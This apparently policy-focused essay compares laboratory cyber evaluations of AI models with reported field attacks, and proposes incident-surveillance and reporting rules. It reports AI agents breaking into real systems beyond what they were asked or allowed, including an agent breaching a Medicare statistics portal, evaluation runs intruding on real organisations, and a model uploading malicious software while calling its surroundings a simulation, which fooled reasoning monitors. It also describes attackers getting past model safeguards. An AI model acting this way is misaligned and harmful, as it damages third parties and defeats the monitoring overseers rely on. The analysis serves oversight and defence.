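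A provider could also reduce confounding by attackers' skill. When it releases a new model, some malicious users will switch from the old one before the provider catches them. Comparing the techniques that the same accounts tried with each model would keep skill roughly constant. Some attackers would have learned more in the meantime, so the provider should also check whether accounts that stayed with the old model changed their techniques in the same way.

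The comparison depends on detecting T in the same way for both models. If one model had a dedicated detector for T and the other did not, the company would find more T with the first even if attackers tried it equally often with both. To avoid this, the company would have to run the same detector over stored records from both models and count all attempts, including those that the safeguards blocked. It could then compare its own models with each other, but not with a rival's models or open-weight models.

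## Weighing field reports against laboratory results

Once an analyst has written predictions and graded cases, the two can be compared. A test score can be high or low, and the field can produce incidents or stay quiet, which gives four possible outcomes. Seven explanations can make a good test look wrong or a bad one look right, and the analyst should check them in this order:

1. The attackers used a different model or version from the one tested.
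2. Safeguards were on in one setting and off in the other.
3. Attackers have been slow to adopt the model.
4. Attackers are using it, but nobody has detected or reported them.
5. The evaluators failed to get the model's best performance (weak elicitation).
6. A skilled person did the difficult part of the attack.
7. The report is wrong about AI's role (false attribution).

The first two come first because they usually require only a look at the records, and a mismatch can end the comparison. False attribution comes last because someone should already have graded the evidence of AI use. If no one has, false attribution should come first.

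| Test result | Field | Explanations to check, in order | If none of them applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Incidents | Version, safeguards, human skill, false attribution | The test predicted real attacks on similar targets |
| Low | Quiet | Version, safeguards, slow adoption, missed detection, weak elicitation | The model probably lacks the ability |
| High | Quiet | Version, safeguards, slow adoption, missed detection | The test overstated the danger |
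| Low | Incidents | Version, safeguards, weak elicitation, human skill, false attribution | The test missed a real ability |

### The four outcomes in practice

A laboratory result and a field incident can show the same capability without involving the same model. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They gave it security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Less than three weeks later, Google described exploit_agent, which attackers had built to do much the same with fixes for web software. Press accounts of exploit_agent don't name its models, so the incident can't confirm the laboratory result for GLM-5.3. Together, the two findings support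 only the broader claim that some current models can turn fixes into exploits.

Extra effort can also make field reports match laboratory results. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compares Claude Mythos Preview's high test scores with the number of serious software flaws that 21 organisations recorded after Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders. That number was above its 2025 baseline by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May. However, the programme included up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, according to the maintainers.

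Low evaluation scores and a scarcity of incident reports may have the same cause. If nobody has yet worked out how to get a model to complete a long attack, evaluators and attackers will both fail with it, and a better agent framework could help both. Analysts should therefore date a conclusion of "low risk" and check it again when agent frameworks improve.

GLM-5.3 scored high on evaluations, but there was little sign of harm in the field at first. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his earlier argument that people who feared open-weight models had made a falsifiable prediction and were likely to be wrong. More than a month after Z.ai released the weights, he had seen little public evidence of change. After the "Black October" disclosures, he wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it. A month is too short to rule out slow adoption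 or missed detection. The prediction also had no date or number of attacks, and Lambert concedes that he should have specified what he meant when he said the world would be "fine".

A high score may also be inflated. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular found GLM-5.3 succeeded at multistage attacks, but that the model violated instructions in a separate evaluation. An analyst should check how a model earned its score before concluding that attackers have been slow to use the capability.

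Incidents can occur even when benchmark scores are low. Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in September 2025, yet models still scored zero on CyScenarioBench at the end of that year. The attackers used a custom framework, which suggests that part of the difference may come from weak elicitation, meaning that the benchmark tests did not bring out the models' full abilities. Human involvement may explain more of the difference, because people approved the main steps of the campaign while the benchmark counts only attacks that a model completes alone. The campaign report and the benchmark score could therefore both be correct.

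### What one report is worth

Suppose that, after testing, evaluators think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model can complete a certain intrusion by itself. If it can, the probability of a credible report of it doing so within a year is 0.3. If it can't, the probability of such a report appearing anyway, through error or exaggeration, is 0.03. All three numbers are assumptions. After one report, the probability that the model can do it is

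(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.03) = 0.030 / 0.057 ≈ 0.53.

After a year without a report, it is

(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.97) = 0.070 / 0.943 ≈ 0.07.

One field report raises the probability that the model has the ability from 10 to 53 per cent, because a report is ten times as likely if the model has the ability as it is if the model doesn't. The absence of a report lowers the probability only to 7 per cent, because it is likely either way, with a probability of 70 per cent if the model has the ability and 97 per cent if it doesn't.

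Other assumptions change the result:

| Assumption | Report if the model can | Report if it can't | After one report | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.30 | 0.03 | 53% | 7% |
| Weaker checks on reports | 0.30 | 0.10 | 25% | 8% |
| Nearly every attack is reported | 0.90 | 0.03 | 77% | 1% |
| The report describes an attack that a person supervised | 0.30 | 0.20 | 14% | 9% |

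The last row shows why cases need grading before anyone does this calculation. People can steer a model through an intrusion it couldn't complete alone, so a report of supervised action is only slightly better evidence of independent ability than no report.

Ten news articles about one report should count as one report. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* are two articles about the threat report Anthropic released on 10 September 2026. After its release, journalists were about equally likely to write these articles whether or not Anthropic's account was accurate, so the articles shouldn't change the probability that the model has the ability. An analyst who mistakenly treated ten such articles as independent reports would put the odds that it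 does above a billion to one.

A second investigator with separate evidence adds some support to a field report. In July 2026, Microsoft described the same hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic attributes to a suspected Russian espionage group. The match supports Anthropic's account of how the group stole data, but it isn't evidence that the group used AI.

### Anthropic's September 2026 report

The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case involving Fable or Mythos-class models was one of distillation, which means covertly copying a model's abilities to train a rival.

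Agents did very different amounts of work in the five main intrusion cases. Anthropic labels each group with a "GTG" number:

| Group | What the agents did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Ran commands in victims' systems and rebuilt malware that security products had detected; a person made each targeting decision | Mail records from at least eight organisations, and over 300,000 identity records from a North African authority |
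| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminals | Ranged from helping to write tools to doing nearly all the work in one theft | In that theft, over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking espionage group | Searched for software flaws and gathered information unattended; people joined in during intrusions | About 50 targets, including an education company and a government agency that lost personal data |
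| GTG-50020, Russian-speaking criminals | Tested and attacked web applications without supervision | Attacks on about 30 AI companies in four days, but no access to the unreleased Claude model they wanted |
| GTG-50029, one French-speaking hacktivist | Carried out reconnaissance and reviewed code through a team of sub-agents | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets |

If Anthropic describes its records accurately, we can reasonably be certain that the attackers used AI in all five cases. Even in the most autonomous operations, people were heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them. Anthropic also notes that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins, so a case's autonomy grade is a poor guide to how much harm it did.

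It is harder to judge whether the attacks would have failed without AI. Anthropic says that none of the attacks relied on an entirely new kind of technique, but that the work would previously have required teams of skilled people. "Reduced" therefore fits most of the cases, though that conclusion rests mainly on Anthropic's judgement.

### Comparing the cases with test results

Published tests of these model families measured how far the models got on their own. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, stalling after step 11. In figures that Epoch AI collected, Opus 4.8 completed 16.6 per cent of CyScenarioBench runs, compared with 29.2 per cent for Mythos Preview and 36.7 per cent for Mythos 5.

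The field cases agree with these results in one respect, since in both the models could do much of the work of an attack once they had a way in. The Last Ones provides that access at the start, and most of the intrusions by the ShinyHunters affiliates began with stolen credentials. A model that can get halfway through a simulated network on its own could plausibly be very useful to a criminal who helps when it gets stuck.

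The token theft looks harder to reconcile with the scores, because agents did nearly all the work in a successful attack on a real company. The checks suggest several reasons:

- **Version.** Anthropic's cyber cases name only model families. An attack in August could have involved a newer Opus than the one that averaged 16 steps.
- **Safeguards.** These were public models with safeguards, which the attackers evidently got past at least some of the time. Safeguards can't explain why the models did better in the field.
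- **Elicitation.** Some attackers used frameworks that divided work among several agents and remembered earlier sessions. AISI limited each run on The Last Ones to 100 million tokens, the units of text a model processes.
- **Human skill.** A person had already breached the software provider or directed agents to do so, and "nearly all" leaves room for a few decisive interventions.

False attribution is less likely, because Anthropic could see the model's work in its own records. The targets also differed, and stealing login tokens from a cloud service may require fewer steps than taking over a company network with about 20 machines. The case is therefore good evidence that an agent can do most of a large data theft, but not that the test underestimated Opus.

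Several other comparisons aren't possible. The hacktivist got into a third of the 42 targets, but that figure can't be compared with the 16.6 per cent success rate on CyScenarioBench. Anthropic counted internal access, while the benchmark counts complete attacks, and the hacktivist could choose easier targets or try again by hand. The exploit-writing tests can't be used to check GTG-10007's search for new flaws, which produced more than a dozen possible finds in a month, because those tests mostly supply a known flaw. Epoch AI found no benchmark that could still distinguish the best models by their ability to discover flaws in source code. No test results can be matched to "Haiku" without knowing which Haiku model the attackers used.

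Mythos has the opposite pattern, with high scores and no reported cyber misuse. The second explanation, safeguards, is probably enough to account for this. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, and it says the Mythos safeguards greatly reduce the model's ability to do harmful cyber tasks. Lack of interest is less plausible, since GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. The absence of Mythos cases is therefore an encouraging sign about access controls and safeguards, but it provides almost no evidence of what Mythos could do without them.

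Some people concluded from an early checkpoint's scores that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, but Epoch AI found that the version released to defenders in April was much stronger. An analyst who compared a future incident with the early scores without checking the version could wrongly conclude that the tests had missed something.

### Delay as a prediction

Safeguards can explain a lack of reported incidents only until people can get the same capability without them. Lee and Barry (2026) estimate that delay in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using Epoch AI's cyber index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at the time, scored 160. That put it between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They caution that some models'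 scores come from only a few tests.

Other measures give different delays. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared general rather than cyber scores:

| Source | Open-weight model | Measure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber benchmarks | 6–7 months |
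| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General scores | 93 days |

The estimates vary partly because the sources count the delay differently. AISI measures from the release of one model to the release of another. Lee and Barry's estimate appears to count back from mid-October, when they published it, although Z.ai had released GLM-5.3's weights at least a month earlier. The choice of test matters even more. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a benchmark of known flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on ExploitBench. The CyberGym result would therefore suggest no delay. Epoch AI suspects that the best models have already reached the highest scores CyberGym can meaningfully measure, which would make later models look equal even if they weren't.

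By 23 October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had both reached 171 on the cyber index. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, as estimated, one should reach that score by late May 2027. GPT-6 Astra has also solved the Zero Energy range, so a model that anyone can download might do the same around then. If no open-weight model has reached 171 by the end of August 2027, the estimated delay was clearly too short.

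The delay before open-weight models catch up could change because developers decide what to release. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Moonshot removed cyber material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for safety work. AISI found that the delay had shrunk from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months, but warned that this didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Anthropic's researchers think GLM-5.3 already has in an important respect. Less than six months after the company announced Mythos Preview, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, too, was strong at building complete exploits on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per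 cent of their simulated tests.

The prediction for the field has to have a later date than the one for the laboratory, because attackers need time to adopt a model and investigators need time to find them and publish. Some of the activity in Anthropic's September report was up to nine months old. If attackers took three months to adopt a model released in May 2027 and publication took another nine, the first report might not appear until May 2028. A lack of field reports in summer 2027 would therefore be weak evidence against the prediction.

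An early report could also mislead. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, according to Axios. That finding doesn't establish uncontrolled use of an open-weight model, because an agent's software can be open-source while the model it calls is not. Attackers in Anthropic's report, for example, ran Claude through PentAGI, a public framework. To count the Taiwan attack towards the prediction, an analyst would need to know which model the agents called.

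### Rebuilding an incident as a test

When the checks can't explain a disagreement, evaluators can turn the incident into a new test. Anthropic has done this with cryptocurrency thefts. Its SCONE-Bench contains 405 smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on the Ethereum network) that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. A model gets the code and has to find and exploit the flaw in a simulation. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview succeeded with every contract.

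The benchmark tests models on real flaws that caused real losses, so it doesn't rely on invented puzzles resembling real crimes. But every contract in the test has a flaw, whereas a thief has to find the vulnerable contracts among many others. The models' training data may also include accounts of the older thefts. And once a model exploits every contract, the benchmark can't show whether the next model is better.

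For an attack by an AI agent, evaluators would first ask the investigators for the model version, the attacker's software, the point of entry and a record of each human decision. They would then build a copy of the victim's systems on an isolated network, with invented data and credentials that work nowhere else. For the token theft, this could be a fictional software provider with 40 fictional corporate customers. Running the attack in several ways would help separate the explanations:

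| Run | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|
| The same model version, with the attacker's software and recorded instructions | If it fails repeatedly, the copy is inaccurate or the report overstates what AI did |
| The same, but without the person's instructions after the start | If only this run fails, human skill mattered |
| The same model version, with the evaluators' usual software | If it fails where the attacker's software succeeded, the original test had weak elicitation |
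| Ordinary scripts, with no AI model | If they succeed, the attack didn't need AI |

Each run needs repeating, because agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token range run at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so ten attempts at each of the three runs that use a model would cost about $2,550 in computing. Building an accurate copy of the victim's systems would probably cost far more.

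The results show what to change. If the model succeeds only with the attacker's software, evaluators should use similar software in future tests. If it succeeds only on the copied system, the old range probably left out an important kind of target. Anthropic's cases suggest that one such target is cloud services and login tokens, which Zero Energy doesn't include. If the model succeeds only with a person's help, evaluators can keep the range score, but a company whose safety threshold covers only attacks the model carries out alone should consider adding a threshold for assisted attacks.

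### Acting on one report or waiting

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. A government or company doesn't have to be sure that a report is right before acting on it. In the invented example, the chance that the model had the ability was 53 per cent after one report. If a precaution would prevent the whole loss when the model has the ability, it is worth taking as long as it costs less than 53 per cent of that loss.

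The best reason to act on a single report is that a second may come too late. Reports can take many months to appear, whereas the token theft took about 34 hours, and most attacks may never produce a report. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, a company that waits six months for confirmation could use up most or all of the time defenders have to prepare. Waiting is especially risky before an open-weight release, because the developer can't recall copies already downloaded.

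The best reasons for waiting are that the single report may name the wrong model or fail to mention a skilled operator, and that restrictions also affect defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and they acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can also help people secure their systems. A rule based on one mistaken report could take such tools away from defenders while attackers switched to another model. Waiting is also easier to justify when evaluators can rebuild the attack within weeks, because the delay is then limited and is used to check the report.

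The case for acting is stronger when a measure is easy to reverse. An AI company can warn likely victims, watch for the same technique and tighten access for a few weeks while evaluators rerun the attack. A developer can postpone an open-weight release for the same period. Permanent restrictions should normally wait for the rerun, unless another such attack could do so much damage that even a few weeks would be too long to wait.

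## What a credible surveillance system would need

At present, anyone who wants to check an evaluation against real attacks depends on what AI companies, security firms and journalists choose to publish. A surveillance system would replace those choices with standing rules about what to record, who has to report it and who checks the reports. Its findings could confirm or overturn an evaluation only if it had eight features:

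| Feature | In practice | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared case definition | Every record passes the same four-part test and has the same fields | One body counts a campaign once and another counts it 30 times |
| Duties on those who hold the evidence | AI companies, and the firms that investigate break-ins, must report qualifying cases | Companies decide which cases the public hears about |
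| Protected voluntary reports | Employees, contractors and victims can report without risking their jobs or a lawsuit | Mistakes and near misses stay inside the company |
| Exposure data | Companies count hours of agent activity for each model version | Nobody can turn a number of attacks into a rate |
| Independent assessors | People with no stake in the product see the logs and grade AI's role | The developer is the only witness to what its model did |
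| Deadlines | Separate limits apply to telling victims, telling the government and publishing | Results come out after the model has been replaced |
| Linkage to evaluation records | Incident and test records both give the exact model version and its safeguards | An analyst compares one model's attack with another model's score |
| Published methods | The operator lists what it searched, how it searched and what has changed | A new detector looks like a wave of attacks |

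### Borrowing from medicine and aviation

The FDA's adverse event system is passive, meaning it relies on others to send reports. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily. Manufacturers must report any reaction that is both serious and unexpected within 15 days, and they send most other reports in periodic batches. The same division would suit AI companies. A break-in at a real organisation would need its own prompt report, while thousands of blocked requests for malware could go into a quarterly count. A passive system is fairly cheap and can pick up harms that nobody thought to look for, but it misses most cases and doesn't record total use, so it can't show how often harm occurs.

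Sentinel, which the FDA launched in full in 2016 after a pilot, searches the records of insurers and health systems for cases instead of relying on people to report them. It finds patients who took a drug and counts their outcomes, so its results include the number of people exposed. FDA officials used insurance records from Sentinel's pilot to check the bleeding reports about dabigatran.

Sentinel's design also partly addresses the privacy objection. An AI company's logs contain customers' source code, business plans and private conversations, and a government copy of them would itself be a danger. Sentinel's partners convert their records to a common format but keep them. The FDA sends each partner the same program to run, and usually only summary figures go back. A surveillance body could likewise ask every AI company how many accounts had used each model version to move between machines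 in someone else's network, and how many hours of agent activity there were in total. Someone at the company would still have to read the conversations that the search flagged. The search would also miss some activity, because companies delete logs after a time and some business customers have agreements under which the company keeps none.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects reports of events that witnesses might prefer to keep quiet. In December 1974 an airliner descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly escaped the same accident at the same place, but the warning had not reached other airlines. In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) arranged for such reports to go to NASA, which, unlike the FAA, can't punish pilots.

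NASA removes names from aviation safety reports before sharing them. The FAA does not use the reports to punish the people who sent them, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes. The closest equivalents to these pilots are engineers at AI companies, staff of testing contractors, and investigators whose clients want a break-in kept quiet. Their reports could show where to actively search next, but not how often incidents happen, because nobody would know how many people had seen something similar and stayed silent.

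### How to judge such a system

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention judges disease surveillance by several standard attributes, four of which matter most here. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system finds. Timeliness is how quickly it finds and reports them. Representativeness is how closely the recorded cases resemble all cases. Predictive value is the share of alerts that are real.

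Raising sensitivity usually lowers predictive value. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of a company's million accounts belong to people carrying out cyberattacks. A detector that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other accounts produces about 1,090 alerts, of which 8 per cent are real. A looser detector that catches 99 but wrongly flags one in a hundred of the other accounts produces about 10,100 alerts, of which 1 per cent are real. Catching the nine extra attackers would require staff to examine the activity of about 9,000 more innocent customers. A regulator that demands high sensitivity should therefore say how many innocent people's conversations it is willing to have staff read.

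Representativeness is the hardest of the four to achieve, because provider telemetry misses attacks that use downloaded models. Sentinel has a similar gap, since insurance claims rarely include medicines bought without a prescription. Cloud companies that host open-weight models could report the misuse they find, but their reports would not cover models that attackers run on their own machines.

Investigators could narrow this gap by starting from the victims. Each year, a surveillance body could randomly choose 200 of the break-ins that security firms handle and pay for a full search for traces of AI in each. If investigators found traces in 30, the estimated share among all such break-ins would be 15 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 11 to 21. The true share would probably be higher because some attackers leave no trace. But publicity could not affect which cases investigators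 examined, and the sample would include attacks with any model. Where investigators recovered the model itself, they could identify the exact version from the digital fingerprint of its files. Most threat reports do not identify commercial models that precisely.

### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally to research medical spending, without the safeguards on its public models. Nobody had asked the agent to attack anything, so this was not misuse. The agent retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

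It took three months for the news to reach the Prime Minister's office. The delay had three parts:

| Stage | Dates | Length | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it | 19 June to 12 August, at the latest | Up to 54 days | Monitoring agents while they run |
| From the record to a warning | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | A legal deadline |
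| From the warning to senior officials | 10 to 19 September | 9 days | A staffed contact point |

A reporting deadline would have affected only the middle stage. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of recording the breach, it would have written to the government by 15 August, about 26 days earlier than it did. The longest delay came earlier, because OpenAI found the breach only through a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A deadline that starts at discovery also gives companies little reason to search quickly. A second rule could require them to review agents' logs within a fixed time, such as a week.

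The government caused part of the last delay. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours until a daily check. New York will require large developers to name three contacts whom officials can reach. Governments need to name similar contacts for companies.

Australia has since moved towards compulsory reporting. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that laws starting in 2027 may require AI companies to report breaches. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review. One is to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for cyber incidents involving agents (Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare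 breach* (2026) reports that the planned regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that do not notify the government "rapidly".

The same review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models causing harm. One objection is that the risk of prosecution deters reporting, because a company that reported its agent's break-in might be giving prosecutors their first evidence. NASA's approach would need changes because it excludes crimes, and most of the relevant incidents would be crimes if a person committed them. Full immunity would let a careless company escape punishment by reporting promptly. A better compromise would stop prosecutors from using the report itself as evidence but let them obtain the underlying logs in the ordinary way. It would also make the penalty for hiding an incident heavier than the likely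 penalty for the incident itself.

### The review of 141,006 runs

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Four of these runs hit the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents. None involved misuse. Claude was solving capture-the-flag puzzles and had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

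The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time it published had not noticed the intrusions, so a passive system that relied on victims' reports would have missed both. Anthropic found all three incidents within a day of starting to look, but the earliest had happened in April.

Anthropic counted the runs it searched, so readers can calculate a rate of 4.3 affected runs per 100,000. The denominator is good because it includes only runs in which Claude had a chance to do this kind of harm. Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and ended with seven affected runs, or about 1.5 per 100 million. That rate is roughly 2,900 times lower because the larger set included training environments, evaluations unrelated to hacking and the logs of sub-agents, most of which offered little opportunity for a break-in, not because Claude had become safer. A company could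 make its models look safer in the same way by dividing attacks by all conversations instead of by hours of agent activity.

The wider search followed a mistake in the original one. Anthropic had used an AI agent to pick out the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set that also had internet access. The company discovered this in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The overlooked set contained a fourth incident, from January, so the original search had found at most three quarters of the incidents. The wider search found the same four and nothing else as serious, which is reassuring, although Anthropic ran both searches.

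Few of the alerts in the wider search proved to be serious. An automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, more than a million for each affected run. No human team could have read them all, so Claude reviewed them. But automatic reviewers have weaknesses too. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the incident it considered most worrying, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. The model had kept describing its surroundings as a simulation, which led the monitors to classify its actions as causing no real harm. Human attackers often claim to be running authorised security tests, so misuse detectors also need to check what an agent did, not just the explanation for it.

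Anthropic's account of the causes also changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. After a longer investigation it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and it regretted making such strong claims about what Claude had believed. This is a good argument for independent assessors, even when a company is being open. METR's agreement with Anthropic is a useful model. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. However, the agreement initially runs for only eight weeks, and Anthropic must consent to any extension. A surveillance body would need a right to the same access.

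Public databases don't preserve enough of this detail. The summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) mentions three organisations and misconfigured test environments, but not the model versions or the number of runs. Such databases also contain few cases that companies found themselves. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, traced only 24 of 480 incidents in the AI Incident Database to internal monitoring. This is only weak evidence of how often companies detect attackers, because the study excluded malicious misuse and used automated keyword coding, and companies may quietly resolve many of the problems they find.

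Publishing a search method might help attackers avoid it. Companies can reduce that risk by showing only the assessors the detection rules, such as which sequences of commands trigger an alert. To interpret the results, the public needs to know which records the company searched, how many there were, when each detector started and what share of known cases it found in a test. Likely victims should get technical warnings directly, long before the public report.

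### What the present laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to report "critical safety incidents". The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds. Two involve death or injury, one after unauthorised access to a model's weights and the other after a loss of control over the model. The third is a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. The fourth is harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real.

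A cyberattack would normally have to qualify under the last of these, which requires that the model act without meaningful human oversight and that a single incident involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An attack that a person supervised would therefore fall outside this part of the definition even if it caused $2 billion in damage. Expert-level help with a cyberattack also cannot count as a catastrophic risk, although the same level of help with a biological or nuclear weapon can.

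The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same definitions. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its computing and revenue thresholds match California's. The EU AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" (Article 55) and for AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring or critical infrastructure (Article 73).

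| | California | New York | EU, Article 55 | EU, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Providers of systemic-risk models, normally those above 10²⁵ operations | Mainly providers of high-risk systems |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or less for deaths and serious disruption of infrastructure |
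| Who sees the report | Office of Emergency Services, which may share it with other authorities | An office in the Department of Financial Services, which may do the same | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National authorities |
| What the public gets | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | An anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | No required publication | No required publication |
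| Ordinary cyber misuse | Not covered | Not covered | Only if the harm is serious | Only if a high-risk system is involved and the harm is serious |

Both American laws also require a developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

None of the best-known cases would clearly have reached the American thresholds. GTG-1002 had human supervisors and no known damage on that scale. The exploit_agent break-ins may have been unsupervised, but the public accounts do not suggest $1 billion in damage. The Medicare breach and Anthropic's four incidents apparently would not have qualified either. Hundreds of AI-assisted attacks could therefore succeed in a year when California records no critical safety incidents.

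The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader. It includes serious harm to property, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, even when the AI system causes them indirectly. The voluntary code of practice, which providers can use to show that they comply with Article 55, gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A large AI-assisted theft of personal data might therefore qualify, but a failed attack or a small break-in probably would not. As *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out, reports under the two articles go to different parts of the EU system, and nobody is required to combine or publish them. The Act and the code also require companies to monitor their products after release, but neither specifies how to analyse the results.

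For checking evaluations, the content of the American reports is a bigger problem than their timing. Both laws list four items for the reporting form: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Neither lists the model version. Both laws also require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Adding a version field to the form would let officials connect incidents to these assessments. Outsiders would still have to wait for a yearly summary of incidents, which may have to omit model names to preserve anonymity because the laws cover so few developers.

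California's law protects employees who report problems and New York's does not, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). New York's law better addresses the objection about cost, because it charges large developers for the cost of running the scheme. Its penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller developers of frontier models must report incidents, but the Act sets no fine if they don't.

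Illinois has gone further on independent checks. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028. Auditors who could see a company's misuse records might find incidents it should have reported. But the reporting duty is narrow, so auditing compliance with it would not produce the missing reports of ordinary attacks.

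Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing thresholds to fit a policy's purpose and adjusting them over time. If the purpose is to check cyber evaluations, the reporting threshold should depend on what the AI did, not on deaths or the cost of training. A developer could have 72 hours to report an attack still under way, and 15 days to report any other case where its model gained unauthorised access to a real system. Developers could report failed and blocked attempts as a quarterly count. The number of reports would jump when this duty began, so analysts would need to treat the first year as a new baseline.

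### A minimum version

A university group or a government testing body could start a smaller system without new law. It could begin with the 25 cases in the AI Hacking Incidents ledger in which the AI reportedly ran on its own. Two assessors would read the original source for each case and separately answer the three questions about AI's role. If each assessment took two days, the first round would take 100 working days, or about five months' work for one person.

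The group would also keep a table of published evaluations, with one row for each combination of model version, safeguards and test. It would link a case to a row only if the source named the version or the dates left only one possible version. Many cases would have no link at first, and companies could use the number of unlinked cases to see what their reports leave out.

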